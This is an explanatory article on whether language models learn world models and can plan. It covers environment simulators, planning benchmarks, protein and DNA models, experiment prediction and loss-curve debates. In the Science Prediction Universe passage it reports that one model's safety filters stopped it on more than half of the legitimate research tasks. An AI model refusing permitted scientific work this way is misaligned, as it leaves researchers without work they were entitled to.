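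The last row shows results for whole sequences of actions. Agents acted inside the fine-tuned Qwen simulator, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Except in the shop, the actions succeeded almost as often as when the agents acted in the real environment directly. The simulator had learned from the actions of one fairly strong agent, GPT-4o, and it worked less well for weaker agents that did unusual things. In the laboratory, training the simulator on the actions of four agents raised the relative success of the weaker GPT-4o-mini from 49% to 81%.

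The simulators could also support planning directly. A purchase in the online shop can't be undone, so agents simulated the checkout first and continued shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell to 26%, because repeated checking changed the context in which it acted.

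*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that the Qwen team at Alibaba built to simulate seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, web search and Android phones. The models have 35 billion and 397 billion weights and were trained on more than 10 million records of interaction. They write a chain of thought before each prediction. In one example, a model works out how much memory a program's data will need and predicts the error message that appears when the memory runs out. The models predicted the environments' responses better than existing frontier models did, and agents trained in the simulated environments improved more than agents trained only in real ones.

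Training to predict the results of actions also improved the models' performance as agents on seven benchmarks, which supports the idea that a world model helps with choosing actions. It is unclear how much next-token prediction alone contributed, because the team continued next-token training on interaction records, then fine-tuned the models on reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning.

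### Do errors accumulate?

A plan of many steps can fail because of one bad step, and Yann LeCun's objection that errors accumulate as a model writes rests on the same idea. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that the answer can never return. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens remains acceptable is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

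With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer succeeds 0.004% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the second figure to 37%. If the assumptions hold, a better model can produce longer correct answers but will still almost always fail when the answer is long enough.

The assumption that an answer can't return is the weak one. A model that writes a wrong intermediate result may notice the contradiction a few lines later and correct it. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of going wrong when the reasoning is on track, and a probability *c* of returning to the right track when it is not. In the long run, the two kinds of change balance, and the share of time on track is

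c / (c + e)

With an error rate of 1% and a correction rate of 20%, this is 0.2 / 0.21, or 95%, however long the answer is. The argument then depends on how often models correct themselves, which researchers have to measure.

In the text simulation of a household, small errors did not build up enough to spoil most plans. In the simulated shop, errors did spoil many plans, but when the researchers began the simulation with real search results, the relative success of GPT-4o's plans rose from 56% to nearly 100%. An agent that observes the real results of its actions can correct its predictions in the same way. Errors remain dangerous when nothing reveals them or when an action, such as a purchase, can't be undone.

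### PlanBench and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers have also asked language models for plans and checked whether they work. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses problems that planning programs solve easily, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the block problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and facts with misleading words, without changing the rules, GPT-4 solved almost none. Changing the names would not affect a planner that works from the rules, so the researchers concluded that the models were drawing on familiar text.

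Kambhampati also made a theoretical argument, quoted by Maar and colleagues, that a model can't be reasoning systematically on its own because it takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the problem is. This argument applies well to an answer produced in a single pass, but less well to a chain of thought, which can be longer for a harder problem.

Results changed with the first widely used models trained to reason at length. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and a colleague reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original block problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names. It solved only about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

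In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size, even when the prompt contained a procedure for solving the puzzle. The researchers took this as evidence of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning.

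Critics replied that some of the collapse came from the test. Moving a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models had to write out every move, and the longest answers exceeded their output limits. With an error rate of 0.1% per move, a model would complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same paper had no solution, and the test counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.

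A group of Spanish researchers then repeated the experiments and found that both sides were partly right. The models solved very large river-crossing puzzles when given only solvable ones. But they still made mistakes on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about eight disks. Eight disks require only 255 moves, so output limits didn't explain all the failures.

Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave each move to fresh copies of a small language model and let the copies vote. If each copy independently gets a move wrong 1% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the result shows that language models can carry out a very long plan but doesn't show whether they can devise one.

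Language models have become better at finding plans. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on problems from the International Planning Competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA when the names in the problems were meaningful. It solved fewer when the names were meaningless, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, and many current tests include planning as part of longer tasks, such as operating a computer or completing a job in a terminal.

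These results come from models that were trained with reinforcement learning and write long chains of thought. Without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra still failed most Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which require a kind of planning that the rhyme experiments don't test.

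## Do models represent biochemistry well enough to plan with it?

Unlike a Tower of Hanoi player, a biochemist planning an experiment doesn't have the complete rules, because nobody can calculate from basic physics what most mixtures of molecules will do. A model that plans well in biochemistry must therefore have learned a good part of the rules itself. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in models trained only on protein and DNA sequences, tested whether language models can predict the results of new experiments, and let language models choose experiments in real laboratories.

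### Proteins and DNA as text

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. DNA is a much longer chain made from four kinds of base, and some stretches of it, called genes, encode proteins. Protein and DNA sequences contain no prose, so a model trained only on them can't have learned its biochemistry from textbooks.

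ProGen is a next-token model that predicts each amino acid in a protein from the ones before it, and Evo 2 does the same with DNA bases. The ESM models, which began at Meta, instead learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the protein. *Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies* notes that this lets them use context on both sides of a position, whereas next-token models can use only what comes before it. Much of the evidence about sequence models comes from ESM-2, a family with 8 million to 15 billion weights. These results show what models can learn from predicting sequences, but they are only indirect evidence about next-token prediction.

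Next-token prediction can produce working proteins. In 2023, Ali Madani and colleagues fine-tuned ProGen on lysozymes, a family of enzymes. Some of the new lysozymes it generated worked about as well as natural ones, although their sequences matched known proteins at as few as 31% of positions. One badly chosen amino acid can ruin an enzyme, so the model had learned a lot about which combinations work. But it generated the sequences by continuing the patterns of a family, which doesn't require representing how the chain folds.

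### Reading contacts from a model

Amino acids far apart in the chain can touch once the protein has folded. Biologists call these pairs contacts, and a full list of them largely determines the protein's shape.

Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together across species. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 attracts a negatively charged one at position 90. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two repel each other, and a second mutation that makes position 90 positive can restore the attraction. Classical methods line up the versions of a protein from many species and calculate which positions change together. A gap-filling model can use the same pattern, because the amino acid at position 20 is a clue to the one at position 90.

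The usual way to get contacts out of ESM-2 is a probe on its attention, which *DTIAM* (2023) describes. For a given pair of positions, each part of the attention mechanism has a number *a* for how strongly it connects them. The probe combines these numbers into a probability:

P(contact) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …))

Researchers fit the weights β to proteins whose structures they know. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues developed a method that needs no known structures (*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, 2024). They change one amino acid and record how the model's predictions change at the other positions. For a protein with 100 positions, trying all 20 amino acids at each position gives 2,000 inputs, and the model outputs 2,000 scores for each input (20 amino acids at 100 positions). If a change at position 20 strongly shifts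 the scores at position 90, the two positions are probably in contact.

The researchers tested the method on 1,431 proteins, using only pairs of amino acids more than 24 positions apart. For each protein, they took the strongest predicted pairs, half as many as the protein has amino acids. On average, 80% of these were real contacts, compared with 67% for a classical method and 87% for the attention probe, which was trained on known structures. ESM-2 had therefore learned a lot about contacts without training on any structures.

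### Motifs instead of folding physics

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for this success. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, stored separate statistics for each protein family, or stored short stretches of sequence, called motifs, that tend to touch when they occur together.

Two findings are evidence against the idea that ESM-2 has learned the physics of protein folding. It predicts a protein's structure better when its training data contain more relatives of that protein, which should make no difference to a model that works from physics. It also leads to implausible structures for the shortened versions of proteins that cells sometimes make. One shortened version of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two spiral sections that cover a water-repelling patch in the complete protein. If the rest of the protein kept its shape, the patch would be exposed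 to water, so the chain would probably unfold or take another shape.

ESMFold, a program that predicts structures from ESM-2's activations, predicted almost exactly the same shape for the shortened chain as it has in the complete protein. The average difference was 0.81 ångström, less than the width of an atom. Results were similar for most of the 18 shortened proteins tested. No one had measured the real shapes of these shortened proteins, so the researchers inferred from basic chemistry that the predictions were wrong. AlphaFold2, which works from alignments of related proteins, made the same apparent error.

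To test whether a model relies on whole protein families or on shorter motifs, researchers hid all of a protein except two stretches of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed more. When the stretches were close together in the chain, revealing about 16 neighbouring amino acids on the outer side of each recovered half of the contacts. Revealing the same number at random positions was about a third as effective. In one starch-binding protein, the model missed a contact with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and fully predicted it with 14. This looks like a lookup that succeeds once the model has seen enough of a motif to recognise it.

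Their estimate of storage supports the same conclusion. Recording how every pair of positions varies in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers, far more than the model has. Recording only the pairs that touch would take about 4 billion, close to the 3 billion weights at which ESM-2 stops improving much. The experiments don't rule out that the model also recognises complete folds, but they show that it can predict contacts without them.

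Othello-GPT also relied on many local rules, but those rules gave the right moves even on boards that no legal game could reach. The shortened proteins are a comparable test for ESM-2, and its stored motifs seem to lead to wrong predictions for them. ESM-2 would give a drug designer a confident but probably wrong prediction of what happens when a section of a protein is removed.

### Renaming the amino acids

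In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested whether any motifs ESM-2 stores depend on their particular letters or only on the way positions vary together. They renamed the amino acids throughout all the sequences in a family, so that, for example, every alanine might become tryptophan and every tryptophan glycine. Positions that changed together still do, so the classical method gives exactly the same contacts. The table shows the share of a model's original long-range contacts that it still predicted after the renaming.

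| | Swapped within groups of similar amino acids | Renamed at random |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million weights | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Classical method | 1 | 1 |

After random renaming, the MSA Transformer no longer found most of the contacts. Like the classical method, it takes an alignment of related proteins as input, so it still had all the information needed to find them. On the protein ubiquitin, ESM-2's contact predictions fell from 74% correct to 5%, while the classical method stayed at 32%. Renaming also made ESM-2's predictions of mutation effects much worse.

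Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models match patterns of specific letters instead of calculating which positions vary together. The result rules out the idea that the models only redo the classical calculation, but they could still have chemical knowledge. Read literally, a renamed sequence describes a different molecule, which would almost certainly not fold into the old shape, so a chemist who hadn't heard about the renaming would also stop predicting the old contacts.

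The models tolerate swaps between similar amino acids, which suggests that they represent some chemistry. Lysine and arginine, for example, both carry a positive charge, and exchanging such pairs did much less harm than random renaming. This tolerance grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, while random renaming was destructive at every size. The benefit varied between proteins. Swaps within groups of similar amino acids preserved 68% of ESM-2's contacts in ubiquitin but only 7% in protein G, another small protein.

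### Genes inside Evo 2

Evo 2 bears more directly on the disputed claim because it learned by next-token prediction, on about 9 trillion DNA bases from more than 100,000 species. DNA doesn't mark where genes begin and end, but inferring this helps predict the next base. Cells read a gene's bases in groups of three, each of which stands for one amino acid. The third base can often change without changing the amino acid, so it varies more than the first two. A model can therefore predict better if it tracks whether it is inside a gene and its position in the group of three. This hidden state resembles the one in the repeating sequence of 0, 1 and a random bit, where a predictor also had to track its position in a cycle of three.

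*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, applies a sparse autoencoder to the model's activations, the method used to find passages in the maze networks. It reports features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, for sites where proteins attach to DNA and switch genes on or off, and for structural elements of the proteins that genes encode. The protein features are the most interesting, because a protein's shape is two steps removed from its DNA and Evo 2 was never trained on proteins directly.

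The interpretability company Goodfire found that Evo 2 represents species along a curved surface in its activations, and that the distance between two species along this surface roughly tracks how long ago their ancestors separated. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* distinguishes encoding evolutionary information from reasoning about evolution. A model can estimate which amino acids are likely at each position without being able to infer which sequences in a set descended from which.

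These features describe a state, as the map of cities in Llama 2 does. To plan an experiment, a model would also have to predict what happens when someone changes a gene.

### Does a larger sequence model predict mutations better?

A mutation is the simplest such change, and laboratories have measured the effects of hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers use sequence models to predict these effects without further training. If ESM-2 gives the natural amino acid at a position a probability of 0.4 and the mutated one 0.004, the mutation's score is ln(0.004 / 0.4), or −4.6. A low score predicts damage, on the assumption that evolution has removed harmful variants and the model therefore gives them low probabilities.

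Scale has helped less than one would expect from the falling prediction loss. On ProteinGym, a large collection of measured mutation effects, the rank correlation between ESM-2's scores and the measurements is about 0.41 at 650 million weights and 0.40 at 15 billion. Erik Nijkamp and colleagues found something similar in 2022 with ProGen2, a next-token model in sizes from 151 million to 6.4 billion weights. Larger versions predicted natural sequences better, but the largest was not the best at predicting the effects of mutations.

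Chao Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed that models predict the effects of mutations best when they assign the natural protein a moderate probability. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to the existing amino acid at every position in a familiar protein, it scores every change as very bad, and the score no longer separates harmless mutations from damaging ones. Natural sequences reflect ancestry and chance as well as function, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would be an imperfect guide to which proteins work. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, cites Talpir and Fleishman's finding that simple baselines rival protein language models when a designer has to change many amino acids at once.

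### Molecules in text-trained models

General language models learn about molecules mainly from what people write about them. Some of this knowledge has a clear internal structure. In 2025, Ge Lei and Samuel Cooper found that the names of chemical elements lie along a three-dimensional spiral in the activations of Llama models, and that the spiral matches the periodic table. However, the table appears in many texts, and a model could know it without knowing how elements react.

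Changing the notation is a better way to separate knowledge from recall. Chemists write ethanol by name or as "CCO" in SMILES, a notation that lists the atoms other than hydrogen. As with the mazes in two formats, a model with one internal picture of the molecule should do equally well with both. Bing Yan, Angelica Chen and Kyunghyun Cho compared the two notations on tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction. The language models of 2024 gave the same answer in both at most about 1% of the time. Further training made the answers more consistent but no more accurate, so the models did not already have a good internal picture that they were failing to use with one of the notations.

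Changing a drug's name can also lower a model's score. In a 2024 study, Jack Gallifant and colleagues replaced the brand names of drugs in medical exam questions with their generic names, or the reverse. The models' scores fell by 1% to 10%, even though swapping "Tylenol" for "acetaminophen" doesn't change the drug. The small drop suggests that the models mostly knew the drugs, but it also shows that some of their answers depended on the wording of questions they had probably seen in training.

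### Predicting the results of new experiments

Exam questions can't show whether a model can reason about unfamiliar chemistry. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on questions whose answers experts already knew. Predicting results published after a model's training data end is a harder test, because the model can't have read them.

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, wrote 405 questions about biology, chemistry and physics experiments published after March 2025. Without web search, fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, compared with about 20% for human experts answering questions in their own subfields. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options, so guessing on these and missing the rest would score 10% to 13% overall, not far below the weakest models.

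The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every level of confidence. Yet the models did better on the questions that experts had judged predictable, so they contained some of the relevant knowledge even though their confidence didn't reflect it. Adding background facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, but adding background that the models wrote usually lowered it.

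A rule that ignores the details of an experiment can sometimes predict its results nearly as well as a frontier model. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested models on screens in which researchers switch off thousands of genes, one per cell, to find those that affect a trait such as resistance to a cancer drug. Given a description of a screen, each model had to list the 100 genes most likely to matter. About 22% of the genes Gemini 3 Pro listed were correct. A rule that listed the genes most often important in earlier screens of the same type also got 22%, though Gemini did a little better on a score that rewards putting the most important genes first (0.157 compared with 0.133, where 1 is perfect).

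Repeating an experiment predicted its result nearly twice as well as Gemini did, so random variation between experiments doesn't explain most of Gemini's errors. Gemini did better on highly cited screens, which suggests it had memorized some published results. On 19 screens released after September 2025, language models lost more of their accuracy than a predictor trained only on earlier screens, but they were still the most accurate.

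The newest and most demanding of these tests comes from *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 13 combinations of model and settings, giving each up to eight hours per task, web access, software and a graphics processor. The models had to rank experiments by their results, for instance 13 versions of a reaction by how much product each yields. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. If a model swaps the first two of four experiments and gets the rest right, it scores 0.8.

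On 100 tasks from recently published papers, the models' adjusted average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.48. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, although its safety filters stopped it on more than half of the tasks. Across all models, a typical ranking put about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose many of the tasks partly because they were difficult for GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models would do on an average experiment.

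Another 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments, so the models could not have recalled the results. Twelve of the 13 combinations ranked the results better than chance, which shows that current models can predict some unpublished findings in chemistry and biology. Their accuracy depends heavily on the quantity being predicted. All 13 ranked ten battery electrolytes by electrical conductivity almost perfectly, with scores from 0.89 to 0.95. When they ranked eight solutions from the same series by the range of voltages each can withstand, they scored from −0.55 to 0.07, no better than guessing.

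The models agreed with one another (average correlation 0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared rules of thumb, such as assuming that more of some property always gives a better result. In simulations, the models often calculated a convenient quantity that didn't control the outcome. GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort as at medium effort, with no improvement. The models can carry out the calculations but have more trouble identifying which part of a real system determines the result.

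The study doesn't compare the models with human experts. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) makes such a comparison, with a more favourable result. OpenAI reports that the best of its model's ten submissions scored higher than 95% of 57 earlier scores by human experts at predicting the function of unpublished RNA sequences. However, OpenAI had built the model specially for life-science work.

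### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

In a laboratory, a model can see the result of each experiment before it proposes the next.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this method, researchers break open bacteria and use the extract, called lysate, to make proteins from added DNA in a small tube. The test protein was harmless and glows green. GPT-5 chose the amounts of salts, sugars, nucleotides and other ingredients, the robots mixed and measured the reactions, and the data went back to GPT-5.

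The laboratory tested almost 30,000 different mixtures over six rounds in six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best published result of $698, from a group led by Michael Jewett. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

Besides loading the robots, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, fixed ingredients that dispensed badly, and bought additional ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the lysate, switched to a different DNA template, and gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous best mixture. Results then improved sharply, but because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

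The published figures also show where the savings came from.

| | Previous best | Best mixture in the GPT-5 study |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Protein, grams per litre | 2.4 | 3.04 |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

The laboratory's standard set-up, rather than GPT-5, fixed the amounts of lysate and DNA, which make up more than 90% of the cost. Every reaction contained 25% lysate, compared with 30% in the earlier mixture, and a little over half as much DNA. If the yield and the spending on other ingredients had stayed the same, these reductions would have lowered the cost to about $562 a gram, achieving roughly half of the total saving. Less lysate and DNA would normally lower the yield, but it rose, partly because of GPT-5's mixtures and partly because of the improved lysate. Smith and colleagues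 also took the earlier group's figures from its paper, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the gap.

Some of GPT-5's suggestions show knowledge of biochemistry. It designed the first round without any example mixtures. Before it had access to the earlier group's paper, it noted that the ready-made building blocks of RNA dominated the cost of the ingredients, and proposed cheaper precursors that the reaction itself could convert. The earlier group had found the same solution independently. But biochemists have known for decades how cells make these building blocks, so GPT-5 could have arrived at its proposal by recalling the pathway and applying it to a list of prices.

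Trial and error could explain much of the rest. With 30,000 mixtures, a program that knew no chemistry could find large improvements by making small changes to the best mixture so far and keeping those that helped. Other groups had already optimised such reactions with machine learning. A comparison with an ordinary optimiser, given the same robots and number of tests, would show what GPT-5's knowledge added. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the gains to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred hypotheses at a time, rather than to "being smarter than scientists".

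GPT-5's explanations of its results have the same weakness as its success. In the last round, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap compound that stabilises RNA and DNA, had almost twice the median yield of mixtures without it. GPT-5 plausibly concluded that spermidine helps, but it had chosen which mixtures contained spermidine and may have added it mostly to those that were already good. Smith and colleagues say that GPT-5's explanations need to be tested in further experiments. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it yielded enough of only six to see in a standard test, so the search's results were partly specific to the green protein.

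### Fewer experiments, more knowledge

Knowledge matters more when experiments are too expensive to run in large numbers. In December 2025, OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard method for copying pieces of DNA in harmless bacteria, so that it produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA. Scientists carried out the experiments and reported the results to the model. One of its suggestions combined known proteins in a way the scientists had not seen before, so the model probably wasn't simply recalling a published protocol. It could still have made a good guess based on what each protein does separately.

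Robin, a system of language-model agents that the research organisation FutureHouse introduced in 2025, searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, an eye disease, and proposed drugs that might help cells in the retina clear away debris. People tested the drugs in two main rounds, and Robin analysed the results of the first to propose drugs for the second. The second round included ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which increased the clearing several-fold and beat the best drug from the first. Both drugs block the same enzyme, so trying close relatives of a successful drug, as chemists routinely do, would also have led to ripasudil.

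Rushil Gupta, Jason Hartford and Bang Liu (2025) tested whether language models use the results they receive. The models chose which genes to switch off or which molecules to test, and the results came from existing data rather than a laboratory. In some runs, the researchers shuffled the results so that each experiment returned the outcome of another. The models did equally well, because they were choosing experiments from prior knowledge and not from the feedback. Ordinary statistical optimisers, which have no built-in knowledge of biology but do learn from results, consistently beat them. The models lacked the long reasoning and further training of later ones, but the shuffled runs show that a system that proposes experiments and receives results can succeed without any planning.

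To choose a good experiment, a model has to estimate its own uncertainty, because a result it can already predict gives it little new information. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of up to 16 related experiments and asked for the probability that a new hypothesis was true, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cell. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones about 75% of the time. But their probabilities were so far off that always answering 50% would have scored about as well. The models also tended to overreact to single results, and the order of the evidence affected their answers.

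The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller open model to give accurate probabilities. When this model chose experiments one after another, it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. Much of the frontier models' weakness was therefore poorly calibrated probabilities, which training can correct. Subject knowledge was harder to transfer. A version trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third still gave reasonable probabilities, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

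In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, the software company Benchling tested models on the practical know-how that written protocols leave out. It collected changes that scientists had made to get failing experiments to work, and asked models to find them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%. The models' wrong answers often sounded sensible but treated a sample as pure despite visible signs that it wasn't, or trusted a reading from an instrument that needed calibrating. A plan that wrongly assumes a sample is pure goes wrong at the first step, however well the model predicts the reactions that follow.

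## How much of the ability comes from scale, and how much from reinforcement learning?

The models that ranked experiments and designed reaction mixtures had been through both prediction training and reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show which stage produced the ability. Separating their effects requires information that AI companies rarely publish. In November 2026, OpenAI released the prediction losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve in December.

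### A record of falling loss

Jakub Pachocki's OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence* makes the strongest recent case for prediction. He argues that prediction training creates a model's abilities, that later training draws out particular ones, and that the base model's loss largely indicates what the model will be able to do. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed set of text excluded from training. The table shows the abilities Pachocki associates with each level of loss. The middle column gives the typical probability of the correct token, which is *e* to the power of minus the loss.

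| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

The probabilities in the middle column rise slowly because they are averages over every token, including closing brackets and others that any model predicts easily. The loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. If the whole gain came from one token in ten, the loss on those tokens fell by 1.5, so their probability rose by a factor of 4.5.

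OpenAI's pretraining loss has started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A further fall of 0.07, from 0.76, would bring OpenAI to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. That would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one. But the second line is based on less than a year of models, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

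Mint reports that Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. The loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't capture the gains from written reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and Pachocki expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but less than a quarter if it is 0.30.

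### Code, tokenizers and hindsight

OpenAI's test uses code from the company's own codebase, so a developer could lower the loss on this test by training on more code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix among the things laboratories still adjust. A model could therefore improve on the test without getting better at biochemistry.

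OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, raises the concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a total loss of 24 on a passage of code. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 30 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.80. If it splits the passage into 25 longer tokens, the average is 0.96, although the model predicts the passage equally well. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce longer tokens, which would make the later models look worse than they are and could explain some of the apparent lack of progress between 2023 and 2025.

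Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would avoid the problem, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that companies may need to do this to compare their models. Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

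A more basic problem is that Pachocki matched abilities to losses after he had seen both. He writes that it was not clear in advance that the abilities would appear at those levels. Over the same years, developers improved reinforcement learning, gave models tools and let them work for longer, so almost any ability that appeared late would coincide with a low loss. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the idea that a lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Pachocki made one forecast, for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't say which abilities to expect, so almost any advance would seem to confirm it.

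### Sudden abilities from gradual gains

Even so, larger base models can do things that smaller ones can't. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes on the same kind of text, without reinforcement learning. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the version with 13 billion weights added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, while the version with 175 billion weights was right every time.

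An ability can seem to appear suddenly when a task requires getting many steps right. If a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes 0.5% of such proofs. At 95% per step it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. Accuracy on each step improves gradually, but the share of proofs completed stays near zero and then rises quickly. The loss at which an ability appears therefore depends on how long the task is and how strictly people score it, which makes that threshold hard to predict.

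### Same loss, different abilities

If loss largely describes ability, models with the same loss should be about equally capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki with a more direct comparison. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after prediction training but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

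| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. They score far above GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Better prediction seems to matter too, since GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored ten points more than GPT-4o with a slightly lower loss.

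Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". His figures show that loss alone does not determine what a finished model can do. But Pachocki already accepts that written reasoning adds ability without lowering the loss, and he could argue that o3's ability was latent in its base model.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. Three of Epoch's four measures of ability showed faster progress around that time. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions, in which case it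 helped most on tasks like those in training.

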